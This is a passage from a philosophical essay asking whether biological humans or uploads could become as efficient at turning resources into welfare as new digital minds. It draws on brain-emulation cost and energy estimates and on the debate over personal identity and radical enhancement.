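Hedonic skew, a shift in the balance between good and bad experiences within the existing human range, is the route most open to a living person. Shulman and Bostrom argue that human pleasure and pain evolved to promote reproduction, regardless of the effect on well-being. Hunger limits the pleasure of eating, libido limits the pleasure of sex, and only a few people can enjoy high status at once. Boredom and tolerance reduce most other pleasures. An engineer could leave these limits out of a new mind, and advanced technology might also loosen them in humans. Shulman and Bostrom cite David Pearce's proposal that people could live on "gradients of bliss", without the painful part of the present scale.

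A person who spends ten waking hours a day in a good mood and six in an equally bad one has four good hours on balance. If a treatment turns three of the bad hours into good ones, she has ten on balance, or two and a half times as much welfare for the same food and rent. Turning all six gives her sixteen, four times what she began with. She then has no bad hours left to turn, and a digital mind that was a thousand times as efficient as she was at the start is still 250 times as efficient.

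Shulman and Bostrom give two reasons why such changes may have greater drawbacks in a human than in a new digital mind. The brain surgery or finely adjusted drugs needed may be impossible or expensive, at least at first. A radical change could also destroy the person's identity, or other features of human nature that people value.

Intervening should become easier with time. A drug that works for one person is often cheap to make for millions, and an upload would need no surgery, although somebody would still have to know which part of the program to change. The danger to the person does not shrink in the same way. A mother grieves because she loved her child, and removing her capacity for grief might require weakening her capacity for love. The designer of a new mind doesn't face this choice, because there is no existing person whose attachments the design could damage.

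Hedonic range concerns how intense the best experiences can be. Shulman and Bostrom call this path more speculative, but support it with an evolutionary argument. A fire can end all of an animal's chances of reproducing in a few moments, whereas no single meal or mating gains it nearly as much. If the intensity of a feeling corresponds to the strength of the behaviour it drives, and natural selection set that strength by what was at stake, the worst pains should be more intense per second than the best pleasures. An engineer could then build a mind whose pleasures were as strong as human agony.

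The stakes do differ greatly. Suppose an animal can expect two more surviving offspring, and ten seconds in a fire would kill it. Each second in the fire reduces that number by 0.2. A ten-minute mating with a one-in-ten chance of producing a surviving offspring adds about 0.00017 per second, which is 1,200 times less.

The step from behaviour to feeling is weaker. A person pulls her hand off a hot stove by reflex before she feels the burn, so urgent behaviour doesn't always require intense feeling. An animal that escapes a fire also keeps everything it would have lost by staying, so overwhelming relief might have motivated escape instead of overwhelming pain. One reply is that pain acts at once, while relief comes only after the escape. Shulman and Bostrom offer no measurements, and claim only that evolutionary considerations give their hypothesis "some support". The argument makes it plausible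 that the worst pains exceed the best pleasures, but it doesn't support any particular estimate of the difference.

If the argument is right, a human brain that can produce agony may also be able to produce equally intense pleasure that natural selection never favoured. This is uncertain because pain and pleasure depend partly on different mechanisms. Any bliss beyond what a human brain can produce would remain out of reach for biological humans. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a larger mind might contain a greater amount of maximally intense experience, but it would also need more hardware, so its efficiency might not rise with its capacity.

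### Preferences and objective goods

On desire theories of welfare, a mind needs few resources to fare well if it wants things that are easy to provide or already true, such as the existence of at least fourteen stars. People cannot adopt such desires at will, and someone who wanted nothing else would have given up most of what makes a life recognizably human. But people can learn to want less or to accept substitutes. Shulman and Bostrom expect virtual reality to supply close analogues of the sensory pleasure, knowledge, companionship and achievement that humans want, and biological humans could use it too.

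Some desire theorists would discount part of the gain because they exclude unreasonable desires, such as an obsession with counting blades of grass. A person whose desires take few resources to satisfy may also have a weaker claim to resources under a welfare-maximizing rule, for the same reason as the red-button mind. But she would still be easier to provide for if a state had to meet everyone's needs from a limited budget.

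It is harder to say what a stronger preference would be. Economists usually represent a person's preferences by a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes so that she always chooses the option with the highest expected number. If *u* is such a function, then 10*u* + 3 predicts the same choices. A person who said she now wanted everything ten times as much would choose as before, so her choices could not show whether anything had changed.

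Comparing two people's preferences requires a common scale, and whether a human can gain from stronger preferences depends on which scale people adopt. Some methods give everyone's preferences equal weight, which leaves almost no room for a human or digital mind to become a super-beneficiary through stronger preferences. Shulman and Bostrom object that these methods would give a thermostat as much weight as a person and would ignore the emotion behind a desire. If emotion counts, a person could strengthen her claim by learning to feel her desires more deeply. If the scale reflects bargaining power, she would gain more by acquiring power. Shulman and Bostrom worry that such a scale comes too close to "might makes right" and offers no guidance to people who want to help the weak.

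On objective list theories, better memory, knowledge and concentration could improve a human life, and an upload could probably enhance these abilities much further than a biological human could. On one account of achievement that Shulman and Bostrom cite, the most valuable achievements are hard goals reached through a long hierarchy of plans, so a mind whose attention never drifted would have an advantage. They also break friendship down into loyalty, mutual understanding and a shared past. An upload could build a shared past more quickly by running faster, but only with friends who ran faster too.

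Humans may never be able to attain the most complete form of moral virtue, because every human adult has already done wrong and no enhancement can change that. A digital mind could begin life with extensive moral knowledge and never do anything wrong. Some philosophers hold that a being's welfare consists in fulfilling its nature. On this view, a radically enhanced human would first have to settle whether her nature was still human.

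### Paths that depend on hardware

A digital mind needs no food or medicine, and virtual goods tend to cost less than housing and transport. A biological human can replace some physical goods with virtual ones but still has a body to maintain. A human who uploaded would avoid that expense but would have to pay to run a simulated brain.

Biological brains can hardly run any faster than they already do. *Energetics of the Brain and AI* (Sandberg 2016) explains that an average of more than 3.1 spikes per second per neuron would take more energy than the brain normally consumes, and that blood flow is only just enough to cool a 20-watt brain. But a person who slept four hours a night instead of eight would have 25% more waking life for nearly the same living costs, and one who never slept would have 50% more.

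An upload might be able to speed up far more. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could run thousands of times faster than humans, perhaps millions, given enough hardware. Costs would at first rise almost in proportion to speed, so running faster would barely change an upload's efficiency, but it would let her keep benefiting from additional wealth. An upload who could spend her wealth on speed would largely avoid the fast-diminishing returns that left humans with a tiny share of a very rich society in the previous section's example.

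Copying would let uploads reproduce as fast as other digital minds, but it would not make them more efficient, since ten copies need ten times the resources of one. The copies would together have a larger claim if the allocation rule treated each as a separate person, though Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the same one. A state might also limit copying by law. Humans could not count on a hardware shortage to keep the competing population small, since Shiller expects consumer interest to limit the number of digital minds more than computing power does.

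The owner of an obsolete digital mind could also delete it and immediately run the newest edition on the same hardware. If a more efficient successor replaced a human, the population would become more efficient, but the human who was replaced would gain nothing.

The last path, mind scale, depends on whether large or small minds produce more welfare per unit of resources. Suppose a mind that uses *c* units of resources has welfare *c*^β. If β is ½, dividing one mind's resources equally among a hundred smaller minds gives ten times the total welfare. If β is 1½, merging a hundred equal minds into one gives ten times the total. Human-sized minds are the most efficient only if something special happens near that size, which Shulman and Bostrom consider a suspicious coincidence unless the idea of welfare is itself tied to human nature.

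A biological human can do little to change the size of her mind, but an upload might be able to shrink hers. Shulman and Bostrom point out that much of the cortex processes fine visual detail, and that blind people seem no less aware than sighted ones. The cerebellum, which mainly coordinates movement, might be another candidate for reduction. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) report in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that it contains about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons. If welfare did not depend on it, an upload could perhaps run a much simpler version. Even if the computation required fell in proportion to the number of neurons, this would reduce it by a factor of five at most.

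### How close brain emulation is

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish an emulation, which reproduces the internal causes of a brain's behaviour, from a simulation, which only has to produce the same outputs. An upload would have to be an emulation. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate her style well, but if a friend mentioned a childhood event that the diary left out, the model would probably make up a memory of it. An emulation would have whatever memory of the event she had, if any.

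Nobody has emulated a human brain, or even mapped one at the level of synapses, the contacts between neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest human sample imaged finely enough for such a map is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of a brain. Imaging it produced 1.4 petabytes of data, and experts took over 3.5 hours per neuron to correct the cell-tracing software's errors. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would take about 150 million person-years of full-time work, so uploading would require almost complete automation. The mapping also destroys the brain, which researchers have to preserve after death and cut into very thin slices.

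According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the same project, mapping a brain cost about $16,000 per neuron in 1986 and is heading towards $1 by 2030, with a budget of $100 billion for a whole human brain. The total depends heavily on whether proofreading, the correction of errors in the map, can be automated. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and proofreading it a further $7–21 billion. Any calculation of an upload's efficiency should include the cost of the scan. The developer of a new kind of digital mind could spread a similar cost over millions of different individuals, but a scan of one person yields only that person and her copies.

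Computers can already run models with as many neurons as a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a simulation of 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics processors. It ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time. Its makers estimated the wiring from brain scans that divided the brain into blocks three millimetres wide, so the model does not copy any individual's connections.

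Work on fruit flies has gone further, though less far than some headlines suggested. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fly, and showed a virtual insect that walked, cleaned itself and ate. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, uses an earlier fly model from 2024 to explain how much such work assumes. The map behind that model showed only which neurons connect and how many contacts they share. The modellers took the chemical signals from another program's predictions and gave every neuron the same electrical properties, because nobody can measure each cell. The model predicted which cells would make a fly extend its proboscis in response to sugar, and experiments on live flies confirmed some of its predictions but not others. Philip Shiu, the model's first author, has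 a stake in Eon Systems and co-wrote the 2025 report on brain emulation.

*Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* (Leong, 2026) describes a newer map of more than 166,000 neurons, which programmers soon connected to video games. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault examined these projects in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) and concluded that nobody has uploaded a fly. Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find lacked a complete loop from sensation to movement. He also noted that the map leaves out the strength and delay of each synapse.

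Neuroscientists do not agree on what a scan of a person would need to record. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 of them in *What are memories made of?*. While 70.5% agreed that the pattern and strength of connections between neurons are the main basis of long-term memory, there was no consensus about which physical features are critical. Mood may be harder to preserve than memory. Zanichelli and colleagues report a dispute over whether an emulation would need a detailed simulation of the original body and its hormones. The two brain models they use to estimate hardware requirements leave out long-term changes in synapses and the slow chemical signals that regulate whole brain regions. Without the synaptic changes, an emulation could not form new memories. An upload who wanted to improve her welfare would need all of this to work.

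According to the project's summary, emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons should be possible within the decade. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes a human emulation as "likely a few decades away".

### The energy gap

How much an upload would save depends first on the energy needed to run her. The physicist Lawrence Krauss estimated that a computer with the abilities of a human mind would need over 10 terawatts, about a trillion times as much power as a brain uses. Sandberg replies that this assumes about 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second, more than most estimates for a brain, and the average efficiency of computers then in use. A good graphics processor of the time used about 0.04 billionths of a joule per operation, hundreds of times less than that average.

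Zanichelli and colleagues cite a 2008 range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations per second for a human emulation, depending on how much biological detail it needs. The table uses 10¹⁵, a median estimate of 10¹⁸ that Sandberg reports, and 10²², the lower end of a range he once used "to be on the safe side". The last column assumes that the energy per operation has halved every 1.57 years since 2016, which is the historical rate he gives. Chips would then be about 80 times more efficient in 2026 than in 2016.

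| | Power, 2016 chips | Power, chips 80 times better |
|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 20 watts | 20 watts |
| Whole body, on 2,000 kilocalories a day | 97 watts | 97 watts |
| One person's share of all human energy use | up to 2,700 watts | up to 2,700 watts |
| Emulation, 10¹⁵ operations per second | 40 kilowatts | 500 watts |
| Emulation, 10¹⁸ operations per second | 40 megawatts | 500 kilowatts |
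| Emulation, 10²² operations per second | 400 gigawatts | 5 gigawatts |

The figure for a person's share of energy use is based on Krauss's remark that 10 terawatts is within a factor of two of humanity's total consumption, with that total divided among the roughly 7.4 billion people alive at the time. It includes housing, transport and industry, so it is much higher than the energy in a person's food. On the lowest estimate and with the better chips, an upload would use 25 times as much energy as a brain but less than a fifth of a person's share. At 10¹⁸ operations per second, an upload would use nearly 200 times a person's share.

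The figures for emulation are probably too low for current machines, because they leave out the energy for cooling and for moving data between chips. If each processor in the simulation of 86 billion neurons drew 250 watts, like the one in Sandberg's example, the cluster used about 3.5 megawatts. Because the simulation also ran slower than real time, each simulated second took 10 to 20 million times as much energy as a second of brain activity. Better methods could narrow this gap, since Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that updating synapses only when neurons fire, instead of thousands of times per second, could reduce the computation needed by several orders of magnitude.

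A biological human who gave up everything except food might also cut her energy use by a factor of 28, from 2,700 watts to about 97, not counting the energy needed to grow the food. She would lose almost everything else that makes her life comfortable, unless virtual goods could replace it. Her energy use could not fall much further, since her brain alone needs 20 watts.

### Whether digital minds would stay ahead

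Parity with digital minds would be easier for humans to reach if digital minds stopped improving. But a chip that makes uploads cheaper also makes other digital minds cheaper, and those minds may well have a head start. Caviola and Saad's respondents considered it a real possibility that digital minds will arrive by 2040, which could be well before anyone can upload a human.

An upload also has less freedom to change. She has to keep whatever makes her the person she was, so she can choose from only some of the designs open to an engineer who starts from nothing. Her best option cannot be more efficient than the engineer's, and it can be equally efficient only if one of the most efficient possible minds is a continuation of a human one.

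One reason to expect a large difference, according to Sandberg, is that human thought uses slow and redundant processes. A person needs about an hour to sort a thousand items, while a computer can do it in microseconds. A computer that sorted them by emulating a person would lose most of this advantage. A mind designed from scratch might avoid this loss by working with higher-level representations instead of simulating neurons.

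Sandberg is writing about intelligence, however, and the same shortcuts may not work for welfare. If pleasure depends on activity as complex as that of billions of neurons, a new mind would also need the resources to run it.

Under the square-root rule from the previous section, only relative efficiency affects the shares. If a human has an efficiency of 1 and a digital mind has an efficiency of 1,000, the human receives 0.1% of the resources. If both become a thousand times more efficient, she still receives 0.1%. Her welfare grows about 32-fold because she gets more out of the same share, but the digital mind's welfare grows by the same factor.

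Physics might eventually stop anyone from pulling further ahead by using better hardware, if every mind reaches the limit set by Landauer's principle. The principle sets a minimum energy of *kT* ln 2 for each irreversible operation, such as erasing one bit, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At body temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a 20-watt brain could perform at most 7 × 10²¹ such operations per second. Sandberg, who uses a lower value for the minimum, gets 1.6 × 10²².

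How far this ceiling lies above the human brain depends on how detailed an emulation must be. At 10¹⁸ operations per second, each erasing one bit, a perfect computer at body temperature would run an upload on 3 milliwatts, almost 7,000 times less than a brain uses. At 10²² operations per second, it would need 30 watts, more than a brain uses. Colder computers would raise the ceiling because erasing a bit takes less energy at lower temperatures. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, can get around part of the limit, although correcting errors still takes energy.

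Landauer's principle limits operations per unit of energy, but not welfare per operation. If an upload needs 10¹⁸ operations per second and a new mind with the same welfare needs only 10¹⁵, the new mind is a thousand times as efficient even when both run on perfect hardware. Their efficiency would converge only if a given amount of welfare required some minimum amount of computing and a human mind could get close to that minimum. Nobody knows whether either condition holds. An upload could try to close the gap by replacing parts of her simulated brain with designs that need fewer operations, but the more she replaced, the less of her original psychology might remain.

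## Enhancing existing people compared with creating new minds

A society that wants as much welfare as possible could use the resources needed to enhance people on digital minds instead, either by giving more to those that exist or by creating others. Whether it would ever choose enhancement depends on how many resources enhancement requires, and on whether making an existing person happier is better than creating a new happy person.

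### Replacing one human with ten super-beneficiaries

In *Group prioritarianism*, Hong (2024) asks whether anyone who ranks worlds by welfare alone can explain why super-beneficiaries should not replace humanity. He assumes that the resources supporting one happy human could support ten super-beneficiaries, each with 100 times her well-being. Under the principle he calls Beneficent Replacement, a population that includes a happy human is worse than an otherwise identical population with ten such super-beneficiaries in her place.

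In Hong's example, a world's resources support exactly 100 humans. According to the principle, the world gets better each time one of them is replaced with super-beneficiaries. If every step is an improvement, the final world of 1,000 super-beneficiaries is better than the original world and all the mixed ones in between. Hong rejects this conclusion but finds that almost every theory that ranks populations by welfare supports it. The table shows the results of applying four such theories to his example, with each human assigned one unit of welfare.

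| Value of a world according to | 100 humans | One human replaced | All replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 100 | 1,099 | 100,000 |
| Average welfare | 1 | 10.1 | 100 |
| Prioritarian sum of square roots | 100 | 199 | 10,000 |
| Total, ignoring welfare above the human maximum | 100 | 109 | 1,000 |

This is still an improvement on the prioritarian view, though a smaller one than on the total view. Even someone who sees no value in welfare above the human maximum should prefer ten beings at that maximum to one. Critical-level theories count a life as a gain only if its welfare exceeds some threshold. In this example, they would oppose replacement only if the threshold were above 111 units, so high that every super-beneficiary's life would count as a loss.

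Hong's principle compares worlds regardless of how the human disappears. Someone could agree that the second world is better and still think it wrong to kill her to bring it about. Hong grants that there may be reasons not to kill her even if the result is better, but sets them aside because he wants an answer that people who judge acts by their consequences could also accept. His own proposal gives priority to worse-off groups.

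### Converting the human instead

Hong does not consider a third option, in which the human becomes a super-beneficiary herself. Suppose she is one of the ten, and her former resources also support nine new minds. The world then contains ten beings with 100 units of welfare each, as it would if ten new minds had replaced her. On total, average and prioritarian views, the two outcomes are equally good, because their value depends only on how many beings there are at each level of welfare, not on who those beings are.

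If converting her takes any more resources than replacing her, an impartial welfare maximizer would prefer to replace her. For example, if conversion uses up the resources that one of the ten lives would need, only nine lives remain, with 900 units of welfare instead of 1,000. He would still rather convert her than leave her as she was, because 900 units is far better than one, but he places no value on her survival beyond the welfare in her life.

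Conversion can also happen without creating new minds. In this case, only the human becomes a super-beneficiary. She uses a tenth of her former resources, and the rest goes to other existing people.

### When an upgrade is worth its cost

Suppose a human with an efficiency of 1 has a guaranteed share of resources *s*, and her welfare is proportional to what she spends on living. An upgrade would cost *C* and multiply her efficiency by *k*. Without it her welfare is *s*. With it she has *s* − *C* left to live on, so her welfare is *k*(*s* − *C*). The upgrade is worthwhile if

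*C* < *s*(1 − 1/*k*).

The mood treatment in the previous section made a person up to four times as efficient, which would justify spending up to three-quarters of her share on it. A tenfold improvement would justify spending up to 90%. Larger improvements raise the limit only slightly, because she can't spend more than her whole share.

If she receives her share year by year and pays for the upgrade only once, *s* is the total she will receive over her remaining life. An upgrade that costs 20 years' income pays for itself after 40 years if it doubles her efficiency, and after about 22 if it increases her efficiency tenfold. A longer life therefore makes an expensive upgrade more attractive. But someone who needs nearly all her income for food and rent would have to borrow to pay for it.

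Without a guaranteed share, the human has to compete for *s*. An allocator who wants to maximize welfare could give *s* to a digital mind with an efficiency of *K*, producing *Ks* units of welfare. The allocator will fund the human's upgrade only if *k*(*s* − *C*) exceeds *Ks*, that is, if *C* is less than *s*(1 − *K*/*k*). In the next table, *K* is 1,000.

| Her efficiency after the upgrade | Most she should pay from a guaranteed share | Most the allocator would pay |
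|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75% of *s* | nothing |
| 100 | 99% | nothing |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | nothing |
| 1,100 | 99.9% | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 99.95% | 50% |

An enhanced human has to benefit from resources more efficiently than the digital mind does, by enough to make up for the resources the allocator spends on her upgrade and can no longer give her. That will be hard if, as the previous section argued, the best design that preserves a particular human cannot be more efficient than the best design overall.

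Creating a digital mind also has a cost, *D*, so an allocator choosing between enhancing a person and creating a new mind compares *k*(*s* − *C*) with *K*(*s* − *D*). If the two would be equally efficient, the allocator chooses whichever is cheaper to produce. This will usually be the new mind, because its developer can mass-produce it.

An unenhanced human therefore needs resources to acquire the capacity that would justify giving her resources. She can escape this circle by paying for the upgrade from her own property before the allocator divides anything. Suppose the upgrade costs 5% of *s* and raises her efficiency to 1,001. If *s* is one unit and the allocator had to pay for the upgrade, he would get about 951 units of welfare by upgrading her and giving her the rest, or 1,000 by giving everything to the digital mind, so he would refuse. If she has already paid, he compares 1,001 with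 1,000 and gives her everything. Her payment was still a poor use of resources by his standards, because the same money would have added 50 units of welfare if she had given it to the digital mind, and the upgrade added only one.

With diminishing returns, the allocator might fund an upgrade even if it left the human much less efficient than the digital mind. Under the square-root rule from earlier sections, and ignoring what minds need to survive, the greatest possible total welfare is the square root of the product of total resources and the sum of everyone's efficiencies. For a digital mind with an efficiency of 1,000 and an unenhanced human with an efficiency of 1, that sum is 1,001. Raising the human's efficiency to 100 increases the sum to 1,100, so the allocator could spend up to 9% of all resources on the upgrade without reducing total welfare.

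But the allocator could instead use the money to create a second digital mind, which would increase the sum to 2,001. Even upgrading the human to 1,000 would add only 999, because the human already contributes 1, while the new mind would add 1,000. If both cost the same, he would choose the new mind unless the law or a hardware shortage prevented it, or unless he thought creating a happy being mattered less than helping an existing one.

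### Views that favour existing people

Person-affecting views hold that an outcome can be better or worse only if it is better or worse for somebody. Shulman and Bostrom quote Jan Narveson's 1973 slogan that "morality is about making people happy, not making happy people." On a strict version, replacing a human with ten super-beneficiaries does not improve the world, since nobody in the new world is better off than before. Turning her into a super-beneficiary without creating anyone else does improve it, provided that she survives the change and nobody else is made worse off. People who hold such a view have a reason to fund human enhancement that does not depend on overtaking digital minds.

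Hong argues that the strict version must call worlds with different inhabitants incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. In Hong's example, a super-beneficiary called Super Siri exists in world A, does not exist in world B, and exists in world C with 100 times as much well-being as in A. C is better than A because it is better for her. If A and B were equally good, C would also have to be better than B, even though nobody in C is better off than in B. Incomparability is awkward because an allocator who converted a human and also created nine new minds could not claim to have made the world better, although converting the human alone would have done so.

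A weaker view treats benefits to existing people as especially important but accepts that creating happy people can also make the world better. Shulman and Bostrom think this kind of view may appeal to more people. Suppose the allocator counts welfare in existing people *w* times as much as welfare in new minds. He pays for the upgrade if *wk*(*s* − *C*) exceeds *Ks*. If the new mind's efficiency is 1,000 and the upgrade costs half the share, the human would need an efficiency above 2,000 when *w* is 1, above 1,000 when *w* is 2, and above 200 when *w* is 10. A modest preference for existing people could therefore make up for the cost of enhancement, but not for an enormous gap in efficiency.

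A preference for existing people protects humans only until digital minds exist. Shulman and Bostrom say that the complications of person-affecting principles "drop away" once there are super-beneficiaries, because existing digital minds have the same standing as existing humans. An allocator also doesn't need to create more digital minds to keep producing welfare. Shulman and Bostrom point out that running a mind faster can benefit individuals who already exist and started out slower, which makes speed especially relevant on person-affecting views. A strict person-affecting allocator could therefore spend everything on faster hardware for existing digital minds. Uploads could benefit in the same way, but biological humans could not.

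A strict person-affecting view doesn't protect future humans either. Major policies change who meets whom and which children they have, so a policy that seems bad for people in the next century may leave nobody worse off, because different people would have existed without it. Shulman and Bostrom note that the view would give no reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. For the same reason, it might support enhancing everyone alive today but give no reason to prefer either a future of enhanced humans or one of digital minds.

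Enhancing some humans could also harm the others. Shulman and Bostrom report the philosopher Nicholas Agar's 2010 argument that humans have a reason not to create posthumans (beings with greater moral status, power or potential for well-being), because such beings would have a dominant claim to resources. A human who became a super-beneficiary would have a similar claim. If returns do not diminish, the first person to overtake the digital minds would receive everything, and other humans would get nothing unless she shared it.

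### Whether the enhanced person survives

A person who upgrades herself may not be the one who benefits. If the change is so radical that it ends her existence, the stronger claim to resources belongs to her successor, a different mind with her memories. A person-affecting view then supports the upgrade no more than it supports building a new mind from scratch.

Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, illustrates the danger with Joe Bloggs, an ordinary man who admits that the composer Joseph Haydn has a better life than he does. To become Haydn, Bloggs would have to lose all his memories, goals and skills and his entire personality, so he would probably not survive to benefit from the change.

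Bostrom uses "posthuman" to describe someone whose health, cognition or emotion is far beyond the present human maximum. He argues that a person could become posthuman and keep her memories, her goals and much of her personality. This is clearest for longer life. Someone about to get a treatment that stops ageing might worry that it will go wrong, but she has no reason to fear that she will cease to exist if it works.

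Bostrom is less certain that identity would survive radical changes to intellect or emotion. He thinks it is most likely to survive if the changes happen gradually, through the person's own free and competent choices, and if they add to her capacities without removing the old ones or preventing her from using them. She should also keep her memories and many of her basic desires and relationships, and the changes should make sense as part of her life story. He adds that a change could be good for her even if it did not meet every condition.

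Bostrom sets resource use aside, but his conditions conflict with several ways of raising welfare efficiency. An upload who saved hardware by simplifying her visual system would lose an old capacity. Someone who came to want only cheap things might lose many of her basic desires. If an upload ran a thousand times faster than her friends, a reply that took them a minute would feel to her like a wait of nearly 17 hours, which would strain the friendships. Keeping everything and adding more would probably require extra hardware. The changes that best protect identity may therefore have a higher *C* and a lower *k*.

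If she has a probability *p* of surviving the upgrade, her expected welfare from it is *pk*(*s* − *C*), so the most she should give up for it is *s*(1 − 1/(*pk*)). For a tenfold upgrade that she has an even chance of surviving, this is 80% of her share. By this formula, she should also accept a thousandfold upgrade that uses none of her share but gives her a 1% chance of survival, because her expected welfare would be ten times what it is now. Few people would accept it, which suggests that expected welfare is a poor guide when a person is risking her existence. An impartial allocator can ignore this risk, because if she does not survive, her successor's welfare counts as much as hers would have.

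*The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* (Weir, 2024) contrasts two views of survival. On the intuitive view, a future person either is you or is not, and this is a further fact beyond any physical or psychological connection. On Derek Parfit's view, survival consists in continuity of memory, character and intention, which comes in degrees.

If technicians transfer your mind to a computer and the process preserves enough continuity, Parfit's theory counts the result as you. If they transfer it to two computers, the theory counts neither result as you, because two beings can't both be you and neither has a better claim. Parfit concludes that continuity matters rather than identity, because it would be absurd to treat a second successful transfer as a death when the first alone would have been as good as ordinary survival.

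If Parfit is right, there is no sharp line between conversion and replacement. In the formula, *p* can then stand for the degree of continuity between the person and her successor. Further enhancement is good for her as long as each 1% increase in efficiency reduces continuity by less than about 1%. If the allocator requires strict identity, he has to treat an upload who makes a second copy of herself as if she had died.

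Weir uses Parfit's argument to criticize transhumanists, people who hope to overcome human limits through technology. He argues that they rely on the intuitive view, which makes one's own survival deeply important, to explain why they want to live as posthumans. But they usually rely on the view that survival is only continuity to explain how they could survive an upload. He thinks that if they give up the intuitive view, many will lose interest in becoming posthuman, and the rest will have reason to prefer changes that preserve as much of their psychology as possible. Neither result would suit someone who needed a thousandfold improvement to compete with digital minds.

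David Chalmers offers a defense of uploading that does not rely on Parfit's view. He imagines replacing 1% of a brain with circuits that do the same job, then another 1%, until nothing biological remains. A person would presumably survive the first step, and every later step is much the same. Weir replies that he could also survive having 1% of his brain replaced with a Lego brick, but not having all of it replaced with Lego. Unlike Lego, the circuits keep the brain working, but this helps only if preserving the brain's function preserves the person, which is the point in dispute. Mark Walker is more optimistic. In *Personal Identity and Uploading* (2011), he argues that uploading raises no harder problems of identity than the cases of bodily transfer that philosophers have long discussed.

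### Agar's prudential objection

Agar argues that radical enhancement would be a mistake for most people, even if they could survive it in the strict sense. According to a review of his book *Truly Human Enhancement* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, he compares it to the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which people taken over by aliens keep all their memories but acquire the aliens' values.

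*Radical Enhancement and Perpetual Childhood* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2014) describes two of the premises in his argument about memory: autobiographical memories are crucial to identity, and people reconstruct them with whatever cognitive abilities they have at the time. A radically enhanced mind might therefore reconstruct its human past in a way the person who lived it would not recognize.

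Agar (2014), replying to John Danaher in *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, puts more weight on what people care about. He argues that many of the experiences and achievements that matter most to them depend on human abilities. Readers love Jane Austen's novels for what they reveal about human beings, and people value distinctively human ways of relating to those closest to them. Agar does not think the lives of posthumans or chimpanzees are objectively inferior, but he thinks his own values make it imprudent for him to become either. If he is right, *k* may be the wrong measure for a person deciding whether to be enhanced. Even if an allocator correctly predicted that her welfare would rise a thousandfold, she could still have good reason to refuse.

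Bostrom would reply that people already go through such changes when they grow up. Compared with her infant self, an adult has far greater cognitive abilities and very different feelings, and she has lost some abilities, such as learning a language without an accent. If identity can survive this, it can survive an equally large change later in life. If it can't, losing identity in that sense isn't bad, since nobody thinks it bad for a child to grow up.

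Agar answers that most children want to grow up and look forward to doing what adults do, so it makes sense to judge their choices by what their adult selves will value. An adult who neither wants nor expects radical enhancement can refuse to let an imagined posthuman self judge her marriage or her love of Austen. This is a good answer for people who are content to remain human, but not for someone who, like Bostrom, looks forward to becoming posthuman. Bostrom accepts that becoming posthuman could be bad for some people, such as a man whose deepest commitment is to a wife who does not want him to change. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how many people have commitments that radical enhancement would destroy.

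Danaher suggested that a gradual transition might avoid the problem. Agar replied that dementia is just as bad when it comes on slowly. Agar is right that a gradual change can still be bad, but the comparison is unfair to Bostrom's proposal, because dementia destroys abilities and Bostrom's conditions would preserve them.

Danaher also pointed out that genetic engineering could produce children who were posthuman from birth and had no human identity to lose. Agar agrees that his objection would not apply to them. But in a dispute over resources, these children would be new claimants, and existing adults would be no more efficient.

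Agar allows an exception for people who face something worse. It makes sense to jump from a car speeding towards a cliff, even though the jump might kill you. A rule that gave unenhanced humans nothing could put them in a similar position, and a serious risk to identity might then be worth taking. Enhancement would save them only if it took them past the digital minds, or if returns diminished enough for partial progress to earn them a share. People with a guaranteed share large enough to live on would not be in that position, and Agar would advise them to settle for moderate enhancement.

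## Whether welfare-based allocation starts a race

A rule that gives more resources to people who get more welfare from them gives everyone a reason to become one of those people. *Choosing Expensive Tastes* (Kaplow 2006) describes this incentive for ordinary preferences. A taste is expensive if its holder needs more resources than other people to reach the same welfare. If people with expensive tastes also gain less from each extra unit of resources, a utilitarian state would give them less money, and the money they had would do less for them. People would therefore have a reason to develop inexpensive tastes, and Kaplow points out that everyone would be better off if everyone did so.

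A race to become more efficient at turning resources into welfare can be productive. If a hundred people with equal shares all learn to live twice as well on the same income, their shares stay the same and each is twice as well off. But a claimant who improves alone gains partly by drawing resources away from the others, and this can lead everyone to put more into enhancement than it is worth.

### How strong the incentive is

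A simple model extends Kaplow's point. Suppose *n* beings share *R* units of resources, and a being with efficiency *k* that receives *x* units has welfare *k*·*x*. The rule makes shares proportional to efficiency, as the square-root rule from earlier sections does. If *S* is the sum of everyone's efficiencies, a being with efficiency *k* receives *R*·*k*/*S* units and has welfare *R*·*k*²/*S*.

When she raises *k*, her welfare grows at a rate of 2*Rk*/*S* − *Rk*²/*S*². If everyone starts equally efficient, *S* is *nk* and the rate is *R*(2*n* − 1)/*n*². Each of the others loses welfare at a rate of *R*/*n*², because her larger share leaves less for them, so total welfare grows at *R*/*n*. Her private incentive is therefore 2 − 1/*n* times the social benefit, which is 1.5 times with two claimants, 1.9 times with ten, and approaches twice as the number of claimants grows. If she had a fixed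 share of *R*/*n* instead, her incentive would equal the social benefit.

These figures illustrate the problem but don't predict its size. They assume identical claimants who care only about their own welfare, pay for their own enhancement and make small improvements that the allocator measures perfectly.

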